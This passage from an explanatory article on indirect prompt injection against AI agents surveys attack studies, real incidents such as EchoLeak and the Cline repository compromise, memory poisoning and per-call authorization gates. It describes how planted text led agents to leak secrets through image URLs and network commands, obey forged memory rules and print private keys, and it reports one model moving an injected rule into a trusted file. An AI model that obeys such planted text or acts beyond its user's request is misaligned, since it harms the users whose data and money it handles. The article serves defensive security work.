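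*The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this case. The researchers asked models to prepare a product offer for a customer. The prompt contained the customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, along with a privacy policy and an untrusted memo. Labels marked which parts of the prompt to trust and which took precedence. The memo did make a request, but it relied on the false claim that the task required the customer's personal details.

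Dong and colleagues tested five configurations of DeepSeek and Claude models with six versions of the memo and four versions of the policy, for a total of 120 proposed calls. Models put protected details into 66.7% of the calls under the weakest policy and 26.7% under the strictest. Under the strictest policy, the two DeepSeek configurations disclosed nothing, while the three Claude configurations disclosed protected details in 8 of 18 calls. The differences between models are uncertain because each model made only six calls at each policy level. The overall decline is more informative, and it shows that clear labels and rules reduced the disclosures but did not end them.

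### How often current models give way

Cheaper models were misled by planted text more often than flagships in tests of 27 models summarized in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026), which is mainly an audit of agent frameworks. In each test, the model read text that presented an unauthorized tool call as part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models proposed the call in 60.3% of trials on average, and the 15 flagships in 18.9%. The test harness blocked any real transfer of data, so these figures count proposed actions rather than breaches.

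The averages combine very different results from individual models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro preview never proposed the unauthorized call, but the cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so 98% of the time. Results also depended on the attack. Google's small open-weight model Gemma 3 12B never complied with a crude request for the same action, but complied in 57% of trials when the request appeared to be part of the task, a weakness that a test with only crude requests would have missed.

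Leong's study shows how much the scoring can matter as well. The agent's memory contained a record telling it to preserve certain files, and Leong added a forged record that claimed higher authority and called for deletion. Across 14,294 trials with 29 hosted models, the same data gave three different averages:

| What counted as a failure | Average rate |
|---|---|
| A call to delete the protected folder, under the rule fixed in advance | 1.21% |
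| The same, or a call to delete a folder that contains it | 12.9% |
| Any call to delete | 20.2% |

Leong chose the middle rule after seeing the data, which is normally a reason for suspicion. But this rule seems closer to the harm a user would care about, because deleting a folder deletes everything inside it. The first version of the paper, from August 2026, reported only the lowest figure, and in the October revision Leong asks readers not to cite it for its headline results.

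The forged claim of authority may not have mattered much. In a separate comparison, all ten models tested carried out a casual request in memory that gave a reason but claimed no authority. The developer's instructions made a clear difference. In a further test, where the system prompt explicitly prohibited deletion, 15 models made the deletion call in 1.76% of 7,500 trials, though this test also changed the wording of the attacks.

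AI companies also publish injection tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, covers three kinds of work. For two of these, the security company Gray Swan supplied an automated attacker that had practiced on the test scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. The third set, the browser tests, reused attacks developed against an older model, with ten attempts per scenario. The safeguards include a separate program that inspects tool results before the model acts on them. In the browser tests, they also include a program that reviews the model's proposed tool calls.

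| Test of Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Successful attempts with safeguards | Scenarios with a success, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browser | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

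These figures describe a product that uses more than one model. When a filter detects a possible cybersecurity request, Fable 5.1 hands it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the coding test with the stronger attacker, every successful attack came through the older model, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This is encouraging, but the filter may have diverted the most dangerous requests, so the test doesn't show how Fable 5.1 would have handled them. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews its system card.

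An attack's success rate depends on the attacker's skill as well as on the model. The Decoder had reported that attacks on another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, failed in all 129 of the company's browser scenarios. In the September coding tests, the earlier attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.68% of attempts without safeguards. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, and it succeeded in 90.93% of attempts on the same 40 scenarios. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, because real attackers don't know their target so well and risk detection if they keep trying.

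OpenAI's figures are lower than most of these, but they come from different tests. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, indirect injections succeeded against the three GPT-5.6 models in 3.77%, 3.32% and 2.94% of attempts in August 2026. Direct attacks generated by GPT-Red succeeded against one of them, Sol, about 0.05% of the time. OpenAI describes the later GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than Sol.

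Published defenses against prompt injection have a poor record against determined attackers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, October 2025) found that stronger attacks, adapted to specific defenses, got past them.

### Whether a low failure rate is enough

David C's advice to put safeguards outside the model is sound by Anderson's standards, because a model fails two of the conditions for a reference monitor. First, outsiders can tamper with its decisions, since it has to read a letter before deciding whether to follow any instructions in it. Second, no one can yet analyze a large model well enough to be sure how it will respond to every possible letter. Some designs therefore keep untrusted text away from the model that plans the agent's actions.

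An imperfect defense can still prevent most of the harm, and people accept spam filters on similar grounds. If training reduces the success rate of attacks from 20% to 1%, an agent facing the same attacks will fail one-twentieth as often. Attackers also have to try more often, and David C notes that their failed tool calls can reveal an attack while it is under way.

Whether 1% is low enough depends on how many hostile documents the agent reads and what a failure costs. Over 1,000 hostile documents, a 1% rate means 10 successful attacks on average. If each attempt were independent of the others, the chance that all of them failed would be

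0.99^1,000 ≈ 0.00004,

or about 1 in 23,000. At a rate of 0.1%, there would be one success on average and about a 37% chance of none. Ten newsletters filed in the wrong folder would be a nuisance, but ten rent payments to impostors would be a serious loss. If a single success could expose a company's customer records, even the lower rate would be hard to accept.

The average of ten holds even if the attempts are not independent, but the 1 in 23,000 requires independence. Anthropic's results show how misleading that assumption can be. With safeguards on, the earlier attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 2.05% of attempts. If each attempt had independently had that chance of success, 200 attempts per scenario would have produced at least one success in about 39 of the 40 scenarios. Instead, the successes were concentrated in 18 scenarios, and the other 22 had none.

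When successful attacks are concentrated, some users are more likely to avoid them entirely and others are more likely to be hit repeatedly. In an extreme case, an attacker sends the same document to 1,000 agents that run the same model in the same way. A 1% average success rate could then mean a 99% chance that every attempt fails and a 1% chance that every attempt succeeds, which still averages ten successes. Attackers can also reuse what worked and revise what didn't, so a rate measured on a fixed set of documents may not hold for the next thousand.

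For this reason, a low failure rate is useful but a poor substitute for a check outside the model when one failure would be serious. Outside checks also have gaps. Leong built a reference monitor that required signed records and limited which files the agent could delete. It rejected all 750 forged or otherwise invalid records, and no file outside the permitted area was deleted in 1,350 trials. But in 31 of 42 trials, a deputy with a valid permission caused deletions inside the permitted area, and the monitor could not determine whether anyone wanted them.

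## How ordinary data pipelines carry an outsider's text into an agent

An outsider's text can influence an agent only if it reaches the agent's context, and ordinary software usually takes it there. A carrier is a component that brings an outsider's words to an agent by correctly moving or transforming text. In the rent example, the mail server and the mailbox search are both carriers. The mail server would be useless if it accepted mail only from people with authority over the user's money.

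Text often arrives with some mark of origin, such as an email's sender, a web page's address or the name of the programmer who added a line of code. The mark doesn't prove that the text is true or that its author has any authority, but both are hard to check without it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* contrasts agents with web browsers, which mostly load scripts from explicit addresses over encrypted connections, so a website's owner can limit which sources the browser accepts. An agent that comes across a new instruction during a task has much less information about its source.

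| Carrier | Who can write to it | What it is supposed to do | What happens to the mark of origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail and support tickets | Anyone with the address or the web form | Deliver the message or open a ticket | The sender's address survives in the mailbox, but a tool may return only the message text |
| Web pages and their metadata | The site's owner, and often advertisers and commenters | Show the page to readers and describe it to other software | The page's address survives, but it doesn't identify who wrote a comment |
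| Document search | Anyone who can share a file or send mail that the system indexes | Return the passages most relevant to a question | The index may record each file's owner, but passages from many files arrive side by side |
| Code repositories | Maintainers, contributors and, in public projects, anyone who reports a bug | Store the code and the discussion about it | The version history names each line's author, but an agent that opens the file sees only the text |
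| Logs and database rows | Anyone whose input an application records | Record the input exactly | The time and field survive, but the database may list the application as the writer |
| Stored memory | The user, the agent and, indirectly, the authors of whatever the agent reads | Keep useful information for later sessions | The agent often saves a note without its source |
| Handovers between agents | The sending agent and, indirectly, the authors of whatever it reads | Pass results to the next agent | The sending agent's name survives, but its sources may not |

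A web server's log may include text that visitors' browsers send. When an engineer asks an agent why the site crashed last night, the agent has to read that text. Logs are easy to overlook as a source of outside text because the company's own server writes them.

### Text that software copies unchanged

In January 2025, Aim Security reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works across Microsoft's office software. Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe the attack in *EchoLeak*. It began with an email from outside the victim's company. When an employee later asked Copilot a question about work, its search brought the email into the context alongside internal files that the employee was allowed to read. The email led Copilot to put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's app fetched the image automatically, which sent the details to the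 outsider.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory in June. SecurityWeek reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical and told customers they didn't need to do anything. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said nobody had exploited it. EchoLeak is therefore known only as a demonstration on a real product.

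Reddy and Gujral also mention reports that Microsoft added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's context in some situations. This prevents injected text in those messages from reaching Copilot, but Copilot may then miss mail that the user needs. Microsoft (2025) describes a broader policy of designing products so that an injection does no damage even if it succeeds. Companies can restrict which files Copilot uses, and Microsoft blocks known ways of leaking data. Some actions also need the user's consent. In Outlook, for example, Copilot can draft an email, but the user has to send it.

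A more damaging incident in February 2026 involved the code repository of Cline, which makes an AI coding tool. In December 2025, Cline had added an automated workflow in which a language model sorted incoming bug reports. On February 9, security researcher Adnan Khan publicly disclosed that a bug report could lead this model to take actions that exposed Cline's release process. Khan had tested this on a copy of the repository, according to a statement in the AI Incident Database.

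Eight days later, an unknown party published an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line tool on npm, a registry of software packages. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) attributes this to the flaw Khan had disclosed. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) reports that the intruder used a compromised publishing token, and that the only change was a script that installed the agent OpenClaw on the developer's computer. Cline published a corrected version and revoked the token about eight hours later. By then, developers had downloaded the altered version about 4,000 times, according to an account in LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026).

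Cline stresses that OpenClaw is a legitimate project and that the altered version delivered no malicious code. But the developers had not agreed to install an agent that could act on their machines, and the intruder could have used the same access to distribute something worse. The public bug tracker worked as intended when it accepted a stranger's report, and the workflow then passed the stranger's words to a model.

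Web pages also contain text that readers never see, such as descriptions for search engines. Chat programs and assistants use this metadata to build link previews. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text could lead an agent to leak a secret. They planted instructions in a page's title, description, body or link text, then asked an agent to summarize the page. The agent sent data to the researchers' server in 423 of 480 runs, and in 95% of these its reply to the user looked harmless. It sent no data to the server in 120 runs with clean pages. When the instructions were in the description alone, the simplest version of the attack succeeded in 97% of runs.

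These rates are weak evidence about commercial products. Lan and colleagues used one small model, Qwen2.5 7B, gave it a minimal system prompt and put the secret directly in its context. They acknowledge that this setup favored the attacker. The comparison between defenses is more informative. Enclosing the outside text in warning tags made no difference in 30 runs, while a list of permitted destinations blocked every request.

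The format in which a page reaches the model also matters. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 100 planted instructions from real websites, gave 13 models the pages in four formats, and asked them to summarize each one, for 5,200 runs in all.

| Format of the page | Model followed the planted instruction | Run ended in an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
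| Snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML source code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

A program that converts a page to plain text is a carrier in the strict sense. It does what its users want, but it removes the markup that showed a sentence was hidden from human readers. Khodayari and colleagues attribute the errors to pages too long for some models, and these errors account for little of the difference. Leaving out the failed runs raises the rate for HTML only to about 1.4%.

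Many AI assistants accept web links that open a new conversation with a request already filled in, and an outsider can write that request. In 2026, security researchers at Microsoft reported that companies were using such links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Besides asking for a summary, the request told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Because the assistant receives the company's words as the user's own message, even a model that applied message roles perfectly would give them the user's authority.

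### Text that a model rewords

A summary can make a claim look better established than it was. When one agent passes the account number in the rent letter on to another, the number appears in its report as a finding, although the letter's author only asserted it. Compaction can have the same effect within a single agent's session.

*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) examines such a handover in a four-agent system. A researcher agent retrieved a document that falsely claimed someone had already approved the task. A validator agent then reviewed the researcher agent's summary without being told where the information came from, and an executor agent carried out whatever the validator approved. The team ran 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, three times each.

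The validator didn't approve any of the unsafe tasks, but it treated the claim of prior approval as suspicious and rejected between 49% and 59% of the legitimate tasks. An outsider could therefore stop much of the system's work without getting a forbidden action through. When the researchers added a model that removed such claims before the validator read the summary, wrongful rejections fell from 49% to 7%. The validator then approved 3 of 72 unsafe requests, but a separate authorization check blocked all three.

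This result may not carry over to the rent letter. The validator detected an odd statement in the document that it was approved, but a reviewer would expect a summary about rent to include details like a new account number.

### Text that an agent stores and reads back

In the ChatGPT memory case described earlier, an outsider planted instructions in the assistant's memory that caused the Mac app to leak later conversations. The first-hand report, Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, notes that OpenAI released a fix for the app. TechSpot calls the fix partial. According to Vulcan Cyber, it blocked the route the data took out of the app, but an untrusted document could still cause the assistant to save false memories. Users therefore had to keep reviewing what it had stored.

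Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four ways in which outside text can enter an agent's memory:

- The text asks the agent to save something, and the agent does.
- The developer has told the agent to save useful information, and the model judges the text useful.
- The harness compacts a long session and saves the summary.
- The agent turns a finished task into a procedure that it can reuse, including any step that came from an outsider.

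A saved procedure may be the most dangerous of these because it directly controls what the agent does. In systems that refine their own procedures, each run that finishes without an error can also make a planted step look more established.

To measure the risk, the researchers built 3,240 test cases and ran them on OpenClaw and on Hermes, an agent from Nous Research. Both agents used the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. In each case, the agent did an ordinary task that exposed it to planted text. The researchers then checked the agent's memory for the text or a paraphrase of it. If they found either, they started a new session with a related request to see whether the stored text affected the agent's behavior.

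The planted text reached OpenClaw's memory in 34% of cases on average and Hermes's in 67%. Once stored, it influenced the later session 17% of the time in OpenClaw and 65% in Hermes. Multiplying the two rates for each attack type and averaging the results suggests that about 5% of attempts succeeded from start to finish on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes.

Since both agents used the same model, the difference must come largely from the software around it. Hermes has a looser policy on what to save, and its harness loads stored memories into every new session. OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the agent searches for them. Automatic loading saves users from repeating their preferences, but it also exposes the model to any false memory in every session.

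Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, started one step later, with planted text already in the agent's files. They tested Codex and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a fictional software engineer's workspace containing plain-text files of instructions and preferences. The harness loads some of these files automatically. The researchers added one of three rules to the files, telling the agent to make new programs print the user's private key, to install an outdated package with known security flaws, or to recommend a particular credit card. They then gave the agent a routine task ten times for each combination of model and rule.

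| Model | Printed the key | Installed the package | Recommended the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

Newer models have since replaced these, and each cell covers only ten trials. The columns also aren't directly comparable, because each rule was in a different file. Even so, the table shows that a model's resistance to one rule predicts little about its resistance to another. The 0% for GPT-5.2 in the middle column isn't evidence of caution, because the model treated the rule as legitimate. It didn't run the installation, but in one example it moved the rule into the most trusted file in the workspace.

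The researchers also ran sequences of three sessions, with an unrelated task in the middle. Opus never printed the key, but the rule was still in the file at the end of all ten sequences. It also recognized the credit card rule as a likely injection, yet that rule survived nine times out of ten. In the example the researchers describe, Opus asked the user whether to delete it. This is reasonable because the file belongs to the user, but a later session with a weaker model may obey the rule before the user answers.

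Haiku printed the key in 60% of the first sessions and 100% of the last ones. It had written the key-printing code into the project in the first session, and Gadgil and colleagues suggest that it became less suspicious when it found the code already there. The code was now stored in the project, separately from the rule in memory, so deleting the rule would not have removed the code.

The two studies seem to disagree about how easily outside text gets into memory. Gadgil and colleagues report that outside text rarely led an agent to overwrite its trusted files, but they tried this only in an early exploration and didn't measure it systematically. They also studied files that users mostly write themselves, whereas Dash and colleagues studied memories that agents are meant to update freely. The most plausible explanation is that the risk depends heavily on how readily an agent saves what it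 reads. An outsider's text may also get in without the agent saving it, because developers share instruction files in public repositories, and a user who copies one adopts every rule in it.

### What a filter at the entrance can miss

Many systems use a filter to scan incoming text for signs of manipulation before the model reads it. When software copies text unchanged, the filter at least examines the same words the model will read. It may also catch many of the instructions currently planted on the web, since Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 recurring templates accounted for 95% of them.

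A filter's result is less useful once a model has reworded the text, because the next agent reads a new sentence that the filter never checked. If the filter runs again on the summary, its input is ordinary prose in the style of a trusted colleague. A note can also look harmless when the agent saves it and become harmful months later, when the user asks for a payment. A filter on incoming text doesn't run at that point because nothing new comes in from outside.

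Dash and colleagues tested four filters on their memory attacks. PromptArmor performed best without retraining. It caught 84% of the texts with explicit signs of manipulation but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary facts, past experiences or work procedures, and it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts. Retraining another filter, PIGuard, on memory attacks raised its detection of the ordinary-looking texts from 18% to 47%, but also raised its false alarm rate from 0.3% to 5.3%.

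The researchers conclude that the weakness is structural because plausible planted text is indistinguishable from legitimate text. Their results only partly support this, since a filter caught nearly half of the planted texts while flagging few harmless ones. The claim holds better for the rent letter, because a real landlord who changed banks might send the same words.

Dash and colleagues therefore recommend checks when an agent saves something. A developer can limit what the agent stores, record where each entry came from and inspect new entries before a later session uses them. In their tests, the agent with the stricter saving policy was much harder to poison, though it also retrieved memories differently.

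### How often this happens in real traffic

In the broadest public measurement, Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 planted instructions on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page in 100,000. About 70% were in parts of the page that browsers never display. The researchers regard the total as a minimum because their search could miss disguised or non-English text and covered little content behind logins.

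The largest group of these instructions, with 8,894 instances, was meant to disrupt AI systems, usually by making them produce nonsense. Another 4,093 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 were meant to expose automated visitors. Only 13 were meant to obtain secrets. About 80% were in content from the site's own operator, and 1.4% came from users' comments and posts. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained planted instructions at that time.

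Companies that sell AI or security products have published other counts. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes reports that Google and the security company Forcepoint released in the same week of April 2026. Google used a collection of 2 to 3 billion crawled pages a month, which excluded social media. According to SecurityWeek, Google's researchers searched for known patterns and used human reviewers and Google's own model, Gemini, to remove false positives. This search can't find methods that nobody has described yet.

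Microsoft researchers examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct texts that tried to plant promotional memories in AI assistants. The texts came from 31 real businesses, including some in health and finance. Microsoft has competing commercial interests in the findings because it sells both Defender, the security product its report recommends for finding such links, and Copilot, one of the assistants the links target. The figure of 50 counts different wordings, so it doesn't measure how many people clicked a link or how many assistants saved the message.

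These measurements cover public web pages and links in email, but not sources such as the text of private emails, support tickets and company documents, where an agent is most likely to find data worth stealing or payments to make.

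## Permission to use a tool and authorization of a particular call

If an outsider's text leads a model to propose a payment, a check on the tool call can still block that payment. Many agents have such a check, but it often confirms only that the agent is allowed to make payments, so it would not stop the impostor in the rent example.

### Four questions about one call

A complete check would answer four separate questions:

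- **Is the tool available?** The developer decides which tools the agent may call at all. This decision is called tool exposure, or "capability gating" in some papers.
- **Is the call well formed?** Each tool has a schema, a description of the arguments it takes. A payment might need a number for the amount and eight digits for the account.
- **Are these values allowed?** The user or the company may have approved only certain accounts, or payments up to a certain amount.
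- **Does the call belong to the task?** A payment to an approved account can still be one that nobody asked for.

Per-call authorization covers the last two. Suppose the user has approved the landlord and the electricity company as payees and now asks the assistant to pay the rent, which is $1,200.

| Proposed call | Tool available | Well formed | Values allowed | Part of the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
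| Pay $1,200 to the landlord's known account | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pay "the usual" to the landlord's known account | Yes | No | – | – |
| Pay $80 to the electricity company | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pay $1,200 to the account in the forged letter | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The payment to the impostor passes the first two checks because the false account number has the same format as a real one, so no schema can distinguish them.

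Claude Code's permission rules include both kinds of control. According to Anthropic's documentation, a rule that forbids a tool by name removes it from the model's context. A rule that forbids a pattern of use leaves the tool available and blocks only matching calls.

Calls that only read information need authorization too. Surapani and colleagues count a model's request as a tool invocation if it makes an outside system read, compute or transmit something, even if it changes nothing. OpenAI's guide for companies also warns that approving a familiar service doesn't mean approving everything it can do, since searching support tickets carries less risk than changing records or administering the service.

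### What three frameworks check by default

Developers often build agents on a framework that supplies much of the harness. In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic audited the public source code of LangChain, its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. Mellafe Zuvic examined whether each framework, by default, checks a call's actual argument values against a policy before running the call, and refuses the call if the check fails.

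LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit don't check by default whether a particular call is authorized. LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool by the name the model supplied, usually check the form of the arguments, and run it. Developers can attach functions that observe each call, but these aren't a mandatory check that can block it. LlamaIndex checks that a tool with that name exists and then runs it with the model's arguments. Stripe's toolkit lets a developer restrict the types of action and the access key's permissions. Within those limits, it forwards whatever amount, currency or customer the model supplies. In all three, a developer can add a stricter check.

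Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the consequence in LangChain with a simulated payment service. The demonstration used a fixed output, in place of a manipulated model's, to propose changing a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's default path made the change. A companion demonstration reproduced the gap in LlamaIndex.

For the audit, Mellafe Zuvic tested no live service, reported no specific vulnerability in the three products, and didn't examine any checks that Stripe's own servers may add. The paper also doesn't present per-call authorization as new. The gap matters only when a developer gives an agent tools with real effects and relies on the default path to run them.

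The lack of a default check on the values passed to a payment tool is understandable, since only the developer or the user knows which accounts are legitimate. But a framework could block the tool until someone supplies a policy. Under the current defaults, a developer who never considers the question has no check on those values.

### One payment through a gate

The paper proposes a gate called ScopeGate, which sits between the model and the tools and uses no language model. Suppose the policy for the rent assistant lists two accounts, the landlord's (ending in 4417) and the electricity company's (ending in 2093), and sets a ceiling of $1,500. The assistant proposes a payment of $1,200 to the landlord's account. The gate checks it in this order:

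1. **Tool scope.** The policy lists the payment tool, so the check continues. The gate would refuse an unlisted tool even if the agent had found a way to call it.
2. **Allowed values.** The account ending in 4417 is on the list. The account in the forged letter isn't, so a payment to it would stop here.
3. **Money ceiling.** The amount is a finite number between 0 and 1,500. A slip that turned $1,200 into $12,000 would stop here.
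4. **Protection against repeats.** The harness has supplied an identifier for December's rent, called an idempotency key. Without one, the gate would refuse the payment.
5. **Default refusal.** The payment has passed every stage, so it goes ahead. The gate refuses everything else, including any call that causes an error in the gate itself.

Some of these stages check less than their names suggest. The ceiling applies to each call separately and the published algorithm keeps no running total, so several payments of $1,500 could pass. The fourth stage requires only that an identifier be present, so the payment service has to detect duplicates. The gate also doesn't check whether a call belongs to the task, so it would let the assistant pay the electricity company $80 when the user had asked only about the rent.

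In tests, ScopeGate refused all 48 prepared calls that it should have refused, including calls with altered account numbers, arguments of the wrong type and payments with no identifier. The same tests had exposed an error in an earlier prototype, which rejected amounts above the ceiling but didn't check that the amount was a real number. Mellafe Zuvic then had another model attack the gate for 40 rounds, telling the model the reason for each refusal. The gate refused all 29 unauthorized calls that the model produced. In a separate test, the gate accepted all ten legitimate calls.

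Mellafe Zuvic, who wrote both the gate and the tests, acknowledges that these results hold only for the attacks tried. The test also included only ten legitimate calls. A gate that wrongly refused a quarter of such calls would still accept ten in a row about 6% of the time (0.75^10 ≈ 0.06). And because the gate refuses any restricted value that isn't on its list, all ten calls must have used listed values, so the test didn't cover the case of a landlord who really has changed banks.

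### Keeping the policy out of the model's reach

The forged letter can change the account number in the proposed call, but not the list the gate checks that number against. This protection disappears if the model can edit the list. An assistant that could approve new payees might add the impostor's account because of the letter, and the payment would then pass all five stages.

Mellafe Zuvic therefore requires that no part of the policy come from a model's output, directly or indirectly, even when a developer drafts the policy in advance. The policy must also stay fixed throughout the conversation. With both requirements met, the gate refuses an unlisted account even if someone has tampered with the model during training.

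Dong and colleagues apply a similar principle to private data. In their design, the developer registers each tool in advance, which fixes where its data goes and which arguments it accepts. The purpose comes from the current task. The model can't change the decision to allow a call by writing a different destination or labeling some data as safe to share.

Keeping a policy out of the agent's reach takes some care. Claude Code enforces its rules in the harness, and according to Anthropic's documentation, instructions in a prompt influence what the model tries but not what Claude Code allows. But Claude Code saves some of those rules in a folder inside the project where the agent works, so it treats that folder as protected. One optional mode skips permission prompts even for changes to protected folders, and Anthropic advises using it only in isolated environments.

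### Policies written from the user's request

A fixed list suits a company that pays the same suppliers every month, but a personal assistant may get a different task every hour. Request-derived authorizers relax Mellafe Zuvic's rule to handle such varied tasks. A language model writes the policy, starting with a first version based on the user's request, before any tool has run or any outsider's text has arrived.

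Shi, He and colleagues (2025) describe *Progent*, in which a model writes the policy and ordinary software enforces it. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, and the software blocks any call that no rule allows. In their example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of the user's recent mail, to be posted to the user's account on the chat service Slack. The agent now needs more tools, so the model proposes a new policy.

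Progent then has to decide whether to accept the change. Let A(P) be the set of calls that the old policy P allows, and A(P′) the set that the new policy P′ allows. The change takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that the new policy allows nothing the old one refused. A solver, a program that decides logical questions of this kind, makes the comparison. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval, either from a person or under a setting chosen in advance. Adding the Slack tool is an expansion, but later restricting it to the user's own account is not. If a hostile email persuades the model to add a rule for forwarding the whole mailbox to a stranger, the solver will detect an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

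The researchers tested Progent on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark that plants injections in simulated banking, travel and office tasks. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time with no defense, 2.5% with only the first policy, and 1.0% with policy updates. The 1.0% figure comes from a setting that approved every expansion, so it did not depend on the solver's guarantee. Most of the improvement came from the first policy, a sensible one that a model wrote before receiving any hostile content. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, which kept the number of reviews low.

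*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool's result may lead Progent to loosen its own policy. The solver prevents this only if someone refuses unjustified expansions of the policy.

Letting the model narrow permissions without approval can also leave the wrong ones in place. In the rent example, "Pay the rent" doesn't specify an account, so the first policy might allow a payment to any account. After reading the forged letter, the model could restrict payments to the impostor's account. Because this change narrows the policy, it would take effect without approval and block a payment to the real landlord.

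Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, plan further ahead. Before any tool runs, a model lists the tools that the task should need, in order, with a checklist of values for each. If the agent later departs from the plan, calls that only read information go ahead. Calls that change data or contact someone go to a second model, which judges whether they fit the user's request, and the user decides about any that don't. A third component removes text that conflicts with the request from the agent's memory. The researchers measured what each part contributed on AgentDojo, using the small model GPT-4o-mini:

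| Defense | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 48.3% | 30.7% |
| Fixed plan | 43.2% | 36.2% | 2.1% |
| Plan that a model can revise | 58.5% | 45.8% | 5.4% |
| Revisable plan and text removal | 57.3% | 50.9% | 1.4% |

The fixed plan stopped most attacks, but the agent completed about a third fewer tasks when nobody was attacking it. Most of the losses were in tasks with three or more steps, where the agent is more likely to learn something that changes what it should do next. Allowing revisions to the plan recovered most of the lost tasks but more than doubled the rate of successful attacks, until the researchers added text removal.

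Shi and colleagues criticize DRIFT for letting a model approve the changes without a deterministic check. Li and colleagues measured a 9.4% attack success rate for Progent on AgentDojo, compared with the 1.0% its developers reported. Progent's main tests used the larger GPT-4o, which may explain part of the difference, but the discrepancy is still a reason not to rely heavily on either paper's ranking.

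In *ToolFence* (2026), a language model judges each call when the agent's model proposes it. The judge compares the tool and its arguments with the user's authenticated request, and refuses the call if it is uncertain. The system can also give the judge a label showing whether each value came from the user, a particular tool's output or the agent's model. In the rent example, the label would show that the account number came from a mailbox search, which a list of permitted tools would not show. But the judge is itself a model, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that such a monitor is unpredictable and that attackers can target it with their text.

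All these systems also need a reliable record of what the user asked for. Compaction can corrupt that record by recording an outsider's words as part of the user's request.

### When a harmless-looking permission is too coarse

DRIFT's assumption that reading is safe is common in practice. An agent that asked the user about every step would be tiresome to use, so developers let it run certain commands without asking. Claude Code has a built-in list of such commands, and in 2025 one entry turned out to be a mistake.

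The attack began with text hidden in a code file that Claude Code read. The text led the agent to read secret access keys from another file and then run an ordinary network-testing command. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before this one. The command contacts an address that the agent supplies, which was enough to send the keys to an outsider's server. NIST's *CVE-2025-55284 Detail* attributes the flaw to an "overly broad allowlist of safe commands" and lists version 1.0.4 as the first with the fix, which most users received automatically.

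The developers had approved a command, but the risk came from its argument. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) describes a similar error in Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages. The tool could visit any page on one well-known website without asking for permission. Outsiders controlled some of those pages, and requests for them could carry data out. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.163.

Narrower rules are hard to write when the tool is a command line. Anthropic's documentation calls patterns that try to restrict a command's arguments "fragile", because the same request can be written in many ways. It recommends blocking general network commands, giving the agent a separate tool for approved websites, and using a sandbox that restricts network access regardless of the command. Someone still has to choose the approved websites carefully, as the second flaw shows.

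*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes the underlying difficulty as a semantic gap. The user cares about an effect, such as secrets leaving the machine, but the check inspects only a line of text or a web address. A payment tool is easier to control because the account and the amount are separate arguments with clear meanings.

### Permissions in realistic applications

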